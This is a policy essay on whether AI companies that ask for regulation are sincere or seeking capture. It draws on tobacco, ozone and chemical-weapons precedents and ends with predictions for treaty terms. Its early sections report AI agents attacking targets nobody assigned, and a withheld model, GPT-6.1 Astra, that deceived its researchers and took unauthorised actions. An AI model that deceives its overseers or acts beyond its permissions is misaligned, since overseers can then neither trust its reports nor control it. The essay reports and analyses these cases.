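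A company that wanted to frighten legislators would presumably publicise its accidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes an earlier incident in May involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and another in June at an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first and has not said whether it reported the second to the EU's AI Office. It is legally unclear whether it had to. OpenAI's behaviour looks much more like ordinary corporate embarrassment than fearmongering.

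The incidents show that models can attack targets that nobody chose for them, although the models in these tests had been assigned hacking tasks. They don't show that AI could wipe out humanity. They also aren't evidence of whether Altman was sincere in 2023, because he hadn't seen them yet.

### What did the pauses cost?

Executives can express concern without giving anything up, so actions that require a company to sacrifice something are better evidence of sincerity. Even these actions are evidence only if an insincere company would have been less willing to take them.

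On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

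Giving up a finished model is expensive, but OpenAI lost less by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than it might seem. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before. By 17 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was already ranking a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that lies and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about its customers might have held it back too. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when looking responsible was especially useful.

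OpenAI had also stopped some work that customers never see. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause model training, and that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for concern, preliminary evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The pause probably set OpenAI back somewhat against its competitors. But a company whose agents have just attacked strangers has to fix the problem whether or not it worries about extinction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called such pauses a good first step in Fortune (2026), but said he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

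Anthropic's delay is different because, by Amodei's account, no incident caused it. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

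The six-week delay may do little to slow the technology. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which they think is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

That estimate measures the benefit to the public, but the test of sincerity is what Anthropic gave up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't check how much of that time Anthropic lost. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suspected that the company had just finished pretraining models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody would blow the whistle.

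Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November at $83 each, raising $81 billion and valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). Eleven days later, on the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Using the number of shares implied by the listing valuation, that day's rise added roughly $260 billion to the company's value. Other news may have moved the price, but the delay plainly didn't cause a disaster for shareholders. If investors reward caution, a company that cares only about its share price will be cautious too, at least in public.

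Karpf had already pointed to the planned listing as a sign that Amodei puts business first. The listing also required Anthropic to describe its plans to investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase Nolan highlights in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). The warning is weak evidence of fear, because companies list every conceivable risk in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

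Anthropic's business plan is more revealing. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the plan centres on using AI to improve AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei has said that letting AI build its own successors without human involvement would be dangerous for any company. His proposed speed limit is meant to fall somewhere between ordinary AI-assisted research and that extreme, but Anthropic expects to make its money from work close to that limit.

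Anthropic's voluntary waiting period shows the same tension, since it lasts 14 days and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. A Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the danger to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85 (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

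### Why a company might want a rule only if it binds everyone

In a race, a company that wants the law to require something isn't necessarily obliged to do it alone, so Anthropic's behaviour may not be hypocritical. Suppose two equally strong companies each choose whether to race or slow down. The numbers below are invented.

| | Both race | Only the rival races | Only this company races | Both slow down |
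|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 20% | 18% | 18% | 5% |
| Commercial value to this company | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Total if avoiding catastrophe is worth 100 to it | 90 | 82 | 102 | 105 |
| Total if avoiding catastrophe is worth 10 to it | 18 | 8.2 | 28.2 | 19.5 |

The third row describes a worried company and the fourth a mostly commercial one. If the rival races, both kinds of company do better by racing too, since slowing down alone loses the market and hardly reduces the danger. Yet both would rather have a rule that slows everyone down than a race. So a company that asks for such a rule but refuses to slow down alone could be either kind. The two differ once the rival has slowed down. The worried company then slows down too, because 105 is more than 102, while the commercial one cheats if it can get away with it.

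Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, argues along the same lines. If Anthropic thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well when it moves quickly, but only 60 percent when a rival does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. But every laboratory can consider itself the careful one. If OpenAI's staff believe the same about their own company, both companies will race out of sincere concern.

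A worried company should still be willing to act alone when the benefit doesn't depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, who can find problems in its models whatever OpenAI does. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as committing Anthropic to take only that step on its own, with the rest of the slowdown depending on the whole industry. The six-week delay, announced a month later, went a little further than that commitment.

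Amodei also says Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but no one can test that promise unless it reaches that conclusion.

### Updating on two observations

The evidence so far seems to fit several motives. Bayes' rule shows how much this evidence should change anyone's mind. Each explanation's new probability is its initial probability times the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 100 percent.

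In this example, a company first asks for licensing and later opposes a strict bill, roughly as OpenAI did in 2023 and 2024. The probabilities are illustrative, and each explanation refers to the company's *main* motive, since real motives overlap.

| | Entry-barrier capture | Corrosive capture | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it asks for licensing | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that it opposes the strict bill | 40% | 90% | 25% |

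A company that wants to exclude rivals and one that fears the technology both have good reason to ask for licences. A company that wants weak rules would usually avoid the subject, and would almost always oppose a strict bill. But a company that wants to exclude rivals might also oppose the bill if it exempted startups, and a sincerely concerned one might oppose it because it thought the bill was badly drafted.

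Suppose each explanation starts at one in three. The starting figures then cancel out, and entry-barrier capture ends up with

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.2 / 0.415 ≈ 48%.

The next table gives the results for all three, and then changes one assumption at a time.

| | Entry-barrier capture | Corrosive capture | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the request for licensing | 45% | 9% | 45% |
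| After it also opposes the bill | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Same, if a company that wants weak rules asks for licensing 40% of the time | 29% | 53% | 18% |
| Same, if a sincere company opposes the bill 60% of the time | 34% | 15% | 51% |

Changing a single number can make any of the three explanations the most likely. Two such changes are plausible. A company that expects Congress to do nothing can call for licensing without risk, which would raise the 10 percent to 40. If SB 1047 was as badly drafted as its critics said, many sincere companies would have opposed it.

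The conclusion also depends on what someone believed at the start. Someone who begins 80 percent sure that the company is sincere, and divides the rest equally, ends up at 78 percent. This helps explain why people who have watched the same companies for three years still disagree.

The two observations may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. If OpenAI changed its strategy between the testimony and the bill, for example to satisfy new investors, each observation is evidence of its motive at a different time.

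Better evidence would be support for a rule that hurts the company more than its rivals. A possible example is Amodei's November essay, where Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that an AI law should not weaken existing liability, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before the listing, so it is a much more attractive target for a lawsuit than a startup. A company trying to exclude startups has little reason to ask for this liability, and one that wants weak rules has even less. But so far Anthropic's support is a paragraph in an essay, and the company has not had to choose between a bill with strong liability and one without.

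### Sincere companies and bad rules

Even proof that Amodei or Altman was sincere wouldn't tell a legislator how to vote, because a sincere company can ask for the wrong thing. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His concrete proposal was the waiting period. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. An agency could lengthen the wait later. But if Congress passed the 60-day version because it trusted Amodei's sincerity, and then turned to other business, the public could end up with too little protection.

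A sincere company can also ask for too much, such as a ban on open-weight models that turn out to be harmless.

Self-interest can likewise produce a good rule. A requirement for embedded evaluators would favour Anthropic, as Karpf complains, since it already has them and some competitors would have to let them in. The public would still benefit from having outside evaluators at OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face. Who gains from the requirement matters far less than whether the evaluators are independent and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

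Motive matters where the law leaves a decision to the company. In January, Anthropic will decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start pretraining, and no outside body can overrule its decision. If the law set that standard and an evaluator could report a failure to meet it, the public would have much less need to know whether Amodei was sincere.

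## What happened when other industries asked to be regulated?

Companies in other industries have also asked for rules, sometimes after years of fighting them, and some of these cases are old enough that we know how they turned out. DuPont backed limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, Philip Morris backed federal control of cigarettes, and American chemical makers backed international inspections of their plants.

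### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In the mid-1970s DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation.

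DuPont urged Congress to wait two or three years for the results of research it was helping to fund, and promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. But consumer goods companies soon began dropping CFCs from their aerosols, and federal agencies then moved to ban most aerosol uses. European governments did not follow, so European producers kept selling. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the ban, and overcapacity kept CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade.

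By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several substitutes for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete. The company stopped funding this research in the early 1980s, when estimates of ozone loss fell and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules.

In 1985 British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in production by 2000.

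People still disagree about why DuPont changed its position. DuPont told Congress in 2007 that it had acted on the scientific consensus. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* argues that the company's strategy was always to control the market for replacements. DuPont did have a financial incentive, since it expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two main CFCs. At five times the price, it could sell 60 percent less and still double its revenue, although the substitutes also cost more to make. Customers had little reason to resist. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFCs, a tenfold price rise would add only $9.

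The prospect of strict American rules, as well as profit, helps explain the timing of DuPont's support for regulation. CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont knew of possible substitutes but had shelved them. The substitutes could make money only if governments took the cheaper CFCs off the market. By 1986 that looked likely. DuPont's environmental manager for Freon believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. A treaty offered DuPont a slower schedule than American law might have, and it would also bind the European producers who had gained from the aerosol ban.

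Science had more influence on DuPont's next decision. In March 1988 an international panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. An executive testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, because DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986 and its officials knew that the panel's findings would bring tighter rules. The threat of regulation is probably the best explanation for DuPont's timing, but that threat depended on the science.

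DuPont gained less than it had planned. Electronics companies, its most profitable remaining customers for CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards instead of waiting for a substitute. Congress taxed the extra profits producers could make from the CFC shortage. It also limited some of the substitutes, which damaged the ozone layer too, though less than CFCs did. Congress could take both steps without settling whether DuPont was sincere.

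The treaty hurt some of DuPont's competitors. The other big chemical companies could make substitutes and shared the gains, but most small producers, especially in developing countries, couldn't. Developing countries got a fund to help them pay for the change but no guaranteed right to license the new technology. The public gained a great deal, though some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and according to a case study from the business school INSEAD (2026), scientists documented the ozone layer's recovery about 30 years after DuPont's decision.

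### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for them. Shortly afterwards, Philip Morris began campaigning for Congress to give the FDA authority over tobacco.

McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, studied about 3,000 internal documents that a legal settlement had forced Philip Morris to publish. They found that the company supported regulation mainly to repair its poor reputation, which was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. In a 2001 poll for the company, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of it fell from 50 to 35 percent when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. Executives also thought that regulation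 was inevitable and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write milder rules than a later Democratic one.

Philip Morris's lawyers drafted model legislation, and its lobbyists gave bill language to members of Congress. The company publicly said it had "significant problems" with a House bill, while its public relations firm apparently prepared talking points for the bill's sponsor. Its chief lobbyist told Senate staff that the company would do everything it could to kill any bill repealing a 1965 preemption clause, which courts had read as blocking some lawsuits against the industry. A company lawyer told a congressman that it was "a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because their opposition made the effort look less friendly to tobacco.

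This is much better evidence of motive than anyone has produced about an AI company. It points to corrosive capture, because Philip Morris wanted a regulator with limited powers.

Philip Morris's competitors alleged that the bill was regulatory capture through barriers to entry. Some called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", and a Morningstar analyst told Oneindia (2007) that competitors feared being stuck at their current market shares. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds, which made Camel, called it the most anti-competitive bill in decades, according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. The competitors argued that a company that can't advertise freely has trouble winning customers from the market leader. Even the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which supported the bill, conceded to Investor's Business Daily that it could strengthen Philip Morris's position.

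The law Congress passed in June 2009 was a compromise between Philip Morris and health groups. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) lists its main provisions, several of which differ from what the company had sought in 2000 and 2001.

| What Philip Morris wanted | What the 2009 law did |
|---|---|
| Text-only warnings on a quarter of the pack | Required large picture warnings on the front and back |
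| No FDA power to eliminate nicotine | Let the FDA reduce nicotine, but not to zero |
| No ingredient changes that would make cigarettes taste unappealing | Let the FDA remove harmful ingredients, but exempted menthol from a ban on flavours |
| No new limits on marketing aimed at adults | Let the FDA restrict advertising and promotion |
| Keep the 1965 preemption clause | Let states regulate advertising again, but preempted their product standards |

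The law also exempted products already on sale in February 2007 from the approval that new products needed. Yandle looks in grandfather clauses like this one for "bootleggers", his term for groups that support a regulation because they profit from it. Glantz and colleagues argued that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market and Philip Morris led it.

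The American cigarette market was already very concentrated before the law passed. Philip Morris had 50.7 percent of retail sales in 2008, according to company results reposted by Snus News (2009). The three largest groups had more than 90 percent by 2004, according to *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote "Harm Reduction" Products?*, leaving less than 10 percent for everyone else. But *Q2 2026 Earnings* (2026), from Philip Morris USA's parent company Altria, puts the discount brands of companies outside the three largest at 16 percent of the market. Small rivals have therefore gained ground since the law passed, although they might have gained more without it. The number of big companies still fell, because Reynolds bought its large competitor Lorillard.

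Philip Morris can also still raise prices. A pack of Marlboro cost $10.15 in the second quarter of 2026, 60 cents more than a year earlier, and state taxes accounted for only 9 cents of the rise.

Evidence from other countries gives the rivals' theory some support. *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry* (Mirza, 2019) compared countries that banned tobacco advertising at different times. It measured concentration with an index that sums the squares of companies' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1. Bans raised the index by 0.06, from an average of 0.44, but limited restrictions had little or no effect. The American law didn't ban all advertising, which may be why it didn't freeze the market as Reynolds had predicted.

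The law's health measures have had mixed results. It banned flavours such as strawberry and chocolate, but menthol cigarettes were still on sale in 2026. Within three months, Reynolds, Lorillard and others sued to overturn the law's rules on advertising and labels, and in 2012 an appeals court struck down the FDA's first set of picture warnings. Americans smoke much less than they did in 2009, but Philip Morris's shipments had already fallen by 3.2 percent in 2008, so the decline can't all be due to the law.

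Earlier compromises with the tobacco industry had worked out worse. In 1970 health advocates and tobacco companies agreed to take cigarette advertising off television and radio. Until then, broadcasters had to balance the advertisements with free anti-smoking messages, which were having a bigger effect on the public than the advertisements. The messages ended when the advertisements did.

### The chemical industry and its inspectors

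The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States signed in 1993, bans chemical weapons. Some of their ingredients also go into medicines and pesticides, so the treaty allows international inspectors to visit ordinary chemical plants. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members included DuPont and Dow, spent almost 20 years helping governments to design the system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC* quotes the association as later saying "we helped write the provisions". The industry also tested the provisions in seven full trial inspections.

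Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the amount of oversight depends on how useful a chemical is for making weapons and how much of it a plant produces. Senator Joe Biden described these criteria at a hearing in April 1997, shortly before the Senate approved the treaty (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997).

| Chemicals | Usual threshold | American sites or companies covered |
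|---|---|---|
| Weapons and direct ingredients with almost no commercial use | None given | 11 |
| Direct ingredients with limited commercial use | 1 ton | Fewer than 35 |
| Indirect ingredients with wide commercial use | 30 tons | About 100 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tons | Up to 1,800 |

Most companies in the last group only had to fill in a three-page form that didn't ask which chemicals they made. Oil refineries, plastics makers and breweries were exempt.

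The American chemical industry accepted reporting duties and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in return it kept its export markets. The treaty restricts trade with countries that don't join, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales if the Senate refused to ratify it. The association's president, Fred Webber, also said the treaty would make other nations do what the United States already did. That would raise costs more for foreign competitors than for American companies, but it would also make the ingredients for nerve gas harder to obtain.

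Companies had several ways to protect their secrets. Before routine inspections, the Commerce Department would help a company draft a facility agreement that listed what inspectors could see. If another country accused a plant of violating the treaty, American officials would negotiate which rooms and records inspectors could examine, under a procedure called managed access. The government could also reject individual inspectors, and it would need a search warrant if a company refused entry.

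These protections had limits. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a trial inspection of a rocket propellant plant in which samples taken outside the building revealed classified information about the propellant's ingredients and manufacturing process. A Commerce Department official replied that escorts would control the inspectors' equipment. Bailey answered that an inspector could secretly collect a sample with a device disguised as a pen.

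Opponents said the treaty favoured big companies. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, quoted former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who argued that large companies' skill in dealing with bureaucracies acts as "a sort of barrier to entry" for smaller ones. Sacks now says much the same about AI audits. Wayne Spears, the owner of a plastic pipe company, said he had put off an expansion because of the treaty, but Biden pointed out that it didn't cover his company.

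Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, which had about 200 employees, made a better argument. He didn't mind the form, but he feared that an inspector could learn his company's production methods by looking at its equipment. Large producers of common chemicals had less to lose, since anyone could already license or look up their methods. A rule that treated every plant alike could do more harm to a small specialist. But inspectors would visit at most about 20 plants a year from a group of up to 1,800, and none in the first three years. At Johnson's estimate of $50,000 per inspection, the average cost per plant would be about $560 a year, excluding any losses from stolen trade secrets.

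The treaty did much of what its supporters hoped. Its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Governments owned those stockpiles, so inspections of private companies explain only part of this success. The industry has tried to keep the inspectors' role narrow. Its international association, ICCA, complains that some of the treaty organisation's work on chemical safety implies the industry is fundamentally unsafe.

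### What separated the good outcomes from the bad

A credible threat of harsher rules did not guarantee strong regulation. Both DuPont and Philip Morris expected regulation and tried to get a milder version. Governments tightened the ozone treaty within three years, and the United States later brought its own deadline forward to 1995. But the tobacco law Congress enacted kept terms that negotiators had settled years earlier, when Republicans looked likely to stay in power. Glantz and colleagues criticize health groups for not asking for more after the 2008 election. A weak first version is therefore less worrying if governments can easily strengthen it. Anthropic's leaked bill would have been hard to strengthen, since only Congress could have done so.

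Independent science made it easier to tighten the ozone treaty. DuPont had a scientist on the 1988 panel, but he was the only member from industry, and researchers could measure the atmosphere without DuPont's permission. Tobacco companies had much more influence over the evidence. In 1968 the National Cancer Institute let them join a group studying cigarettes, and a federal judge later found that they used their seats to obstruct its work. The 2009 law nevertheless gave tobacco manufacturers and growers three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific committee.

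AI falls between these two cases. Outsiders can test released models, and some dangerous incidents have become public because they harmed other companies. But the most capable models are often unreleased, and evaluators need the companies' permission to examine them. The November proposals to require access by law would help, as long as the companies couldn't choose or overrule the evaluators.

Limits also work better when regulators can measure what matters. A ton of a given CFC does the same damage whoever makes it, so cutting the tonnage reduces the harm. Tobacco regulators have no equally simple measure, and the 2009 law requires them to consider technical feasibility and the risk of a black market before they set a standard. Compute is the closest equivalent in AI, but a given amount yields more capability each year, so regulators can measure it fairly well and still misjudge the danger.

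Finally, DuPont could replace the banned product, which made little money, with one that promised to make more. Chemical companies gave up even less, because they weren't selling nerve gas. Philip Morris had no proven safe cigarette, so any rule that greatly reduced smoking would also have reduced its sales. How much AI companies would lose depends on the rule. Blocking help with biological weapons would lose them few customers, but a limit on capability would restrict the product they most want to sell.

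Inspections could also expose more valuable secrets in AI than in chemistry. A chemical inspector only needs to confirm that a plant isn't making banned substances, and can often do that without learning how it makes its legal ones. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model deceives its developers may need access to the model's weights, training data and unreleased versions. The company would have good reason to restrict that access, as Dixie Chemical did, but the restrictions could hide the problem the evaluator was looking for.

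## What does each explanation predict for talks on an AI treaty?

As of December 2026, no treaty limits how capable AI may become or lets international inspectors into an AI laboratory, and governments haven't begun formal negotiations on one. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds countries that ratify it, but it deals with human rights and democracy rather than limits on frontier models. Because there is no draft treaty, a company risks little by praising the idea of one. The terms it would accept are more informative, and each explanation of the companies' conduct predicts different terms.

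### Where the talks stand

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence but can't prescribe policy, and the dialogue can't make binding decisions. In July 2026 China founded a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 28 other countries, according to *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026).

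On 1 September the United States opened a G20 meeting in North Carolina by asking the other members not to create new bodies to govern AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, reports that Altman and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, attended in person and Elon Musk joined by video. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and safety.

At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But shortly before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, neither government had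 said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. That understanding concerns weapons and puts no duty on OpenAI or Anthropic. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

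The most ambitious proposal from a government is British. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" in September (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

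- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves science, medicine and the public good, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Almost any company could sign this list, because it contains no threshold, no penalty and no right to enter a laboratory, and it leaves open who would choose the independent experts. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is due to publish more detailed standards before the Miami summit. Politico expects trouble from American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements inside the British government, according to a summary by the Greek news site Enikos (2026).

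Two days before the announcement, Burnham asked Amodei and Hassabis what governments should be doing. He could hardly avoid asking, since they know things about their models that he doesn't. But conversations like these also let companies shape the agenda.

Britain also intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). So a company that wanted weak rules could sincerely welcome the talks, provided they went slowly, because Britain would have no AI law while they continued.

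### Altman's certification plan

Altman has proposed an international body several times, and the design has changed. In its May 2023 post on superintelligence, OpenAI said the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. OpenAI suggested that companies first adopt parts of this voluntarily and that individual countries then follow.

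In July 2024, Altman told Axios (2024) that the world might also copy ICANN, the private nonprofit that coordinates internet names and addresses. The US government helped to set up ICANN in 1998, and unlike the IAEA, it has no inspectors. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again suggested the IAEA as a model (Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026)). In May, OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026)).

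Altman set out the fullest version of the proposal in a Financial Times article on 1 July, calling for a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. The forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make AI available to participating countries and companies that follow the rules. He wrote that it could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against commercial pressure to race (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). Axios describes the forum as certifying countries, companies and safety standards, and using access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

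| | OpenAI's agency, 2023 | Altman's forum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes under it | Any project above a threshold of capability or compute | Countries and companies that want to take part |
| Main tools | Inspections, audits, limits on deployment | Standards, expert analysis, certification |
| Pressure to comply | The agency can restrict a model | Outsiders lose access to models and markets |
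| Who leads it | Not specified | The United States |

The 2026 plan gives countries without a frontier company a good reason to join. A government that wanted the best American models for its hospitals and cyber defences would have to adopt the forum's standards, and might have to keep uncertified models out of its market. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts similar pressure on countries that haven't joined by restricting trade with them in some chemicals.

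But this pressure depends on outsiders being unable to get capable models elsewhere. A country that the forum excluded could download China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only a few months behind the best closed models. Whether or not Altman intends it, the forum would therefore have a standing reason to discourage even harmless open-weight models, because each good one makes certification less valuable.

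The comparison with nuclear power also shows how a treaty can favor those already ahead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1 January 1967. All other members must accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material, while those five open only the civilian sites they choose. The treaty has probably prevented a lot of proliferation, but an AI treaty with the same grandfather clause would require inspections of everyone except the companies already in the lead.

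SiliconANGLE identifies enforcement as the open question, since outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. The 2023 proposal called for inspectors to address this. Altman still names the IAEA as a model, so he may still want inspectors, but the powers he lists in 2026 work mainly by offering and withholding access.

### The other companies and the employees' letter

According to Axios, Amodei and Hassabis also want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Hassabis proposes a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Amodei has said less about institutions than about the order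 of events, in which democratic countries would go first.

Görgen, who has advised Brazil's trade ministry, objects to the three plans as a group, calling them institutions "pre-designed by the regulated". He worries that countries outside Washington's circle will have to accept rules they had no part in writing. His objection is to who drafts the rules, so it would apply even if the rules turned out to be strict.

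On 28 July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They say the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the frontier, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

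The signers were worried about recursive self-improvement, but they didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause but not a pause itself. That option requires a way for rivals, including foreign ones, to check that a company has slowed down, because whoever cheats on an agreement nobody can verify gains an advantage.

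Unusually, the letter is evidence against a capture motive, because verification tools would work on the signers' own employers and a company trying to exclude startups has no use for them. But the letter specifies no limit, date or inspector, and signing it required very little of the signers. In its request to the G20 five weeks later, the government the letter addressed did not call for building any such tools.

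### Predictions for eight treaty terms

The table assumes a company that sells closed models at or near the frontier. An open-weight developer such as Meta, or a chip seller such as Nvidia, would have different interests in several rows.

| Treaty term | Entry-barrier capture | Corrosive capture | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and exemptions | Low thresholds, with exemptions for models already on sale | High thresholds and long delays | Thresholds that follow danger and cover the company's own existing models |
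| Certification for market access | Slow, costly certificates, with founding companies certified early | One easy certificate that every country must accept | Strict certificates that the company itself could lose |
| Open-weight models | A ban or recall duty above a fixed size | Little interest | Limits that depend on the results of tests |
| Caps on the leaders | Limits on speed that preserve the company's lead | No caps, or caps far above current models | Caps that take effect soon, if rivals face them too |
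| On-site inspection | Thorough for applicants and foreigners, light for members | Paperwork instead of visits | Inspection of its own laboratories, with protection for secrets |
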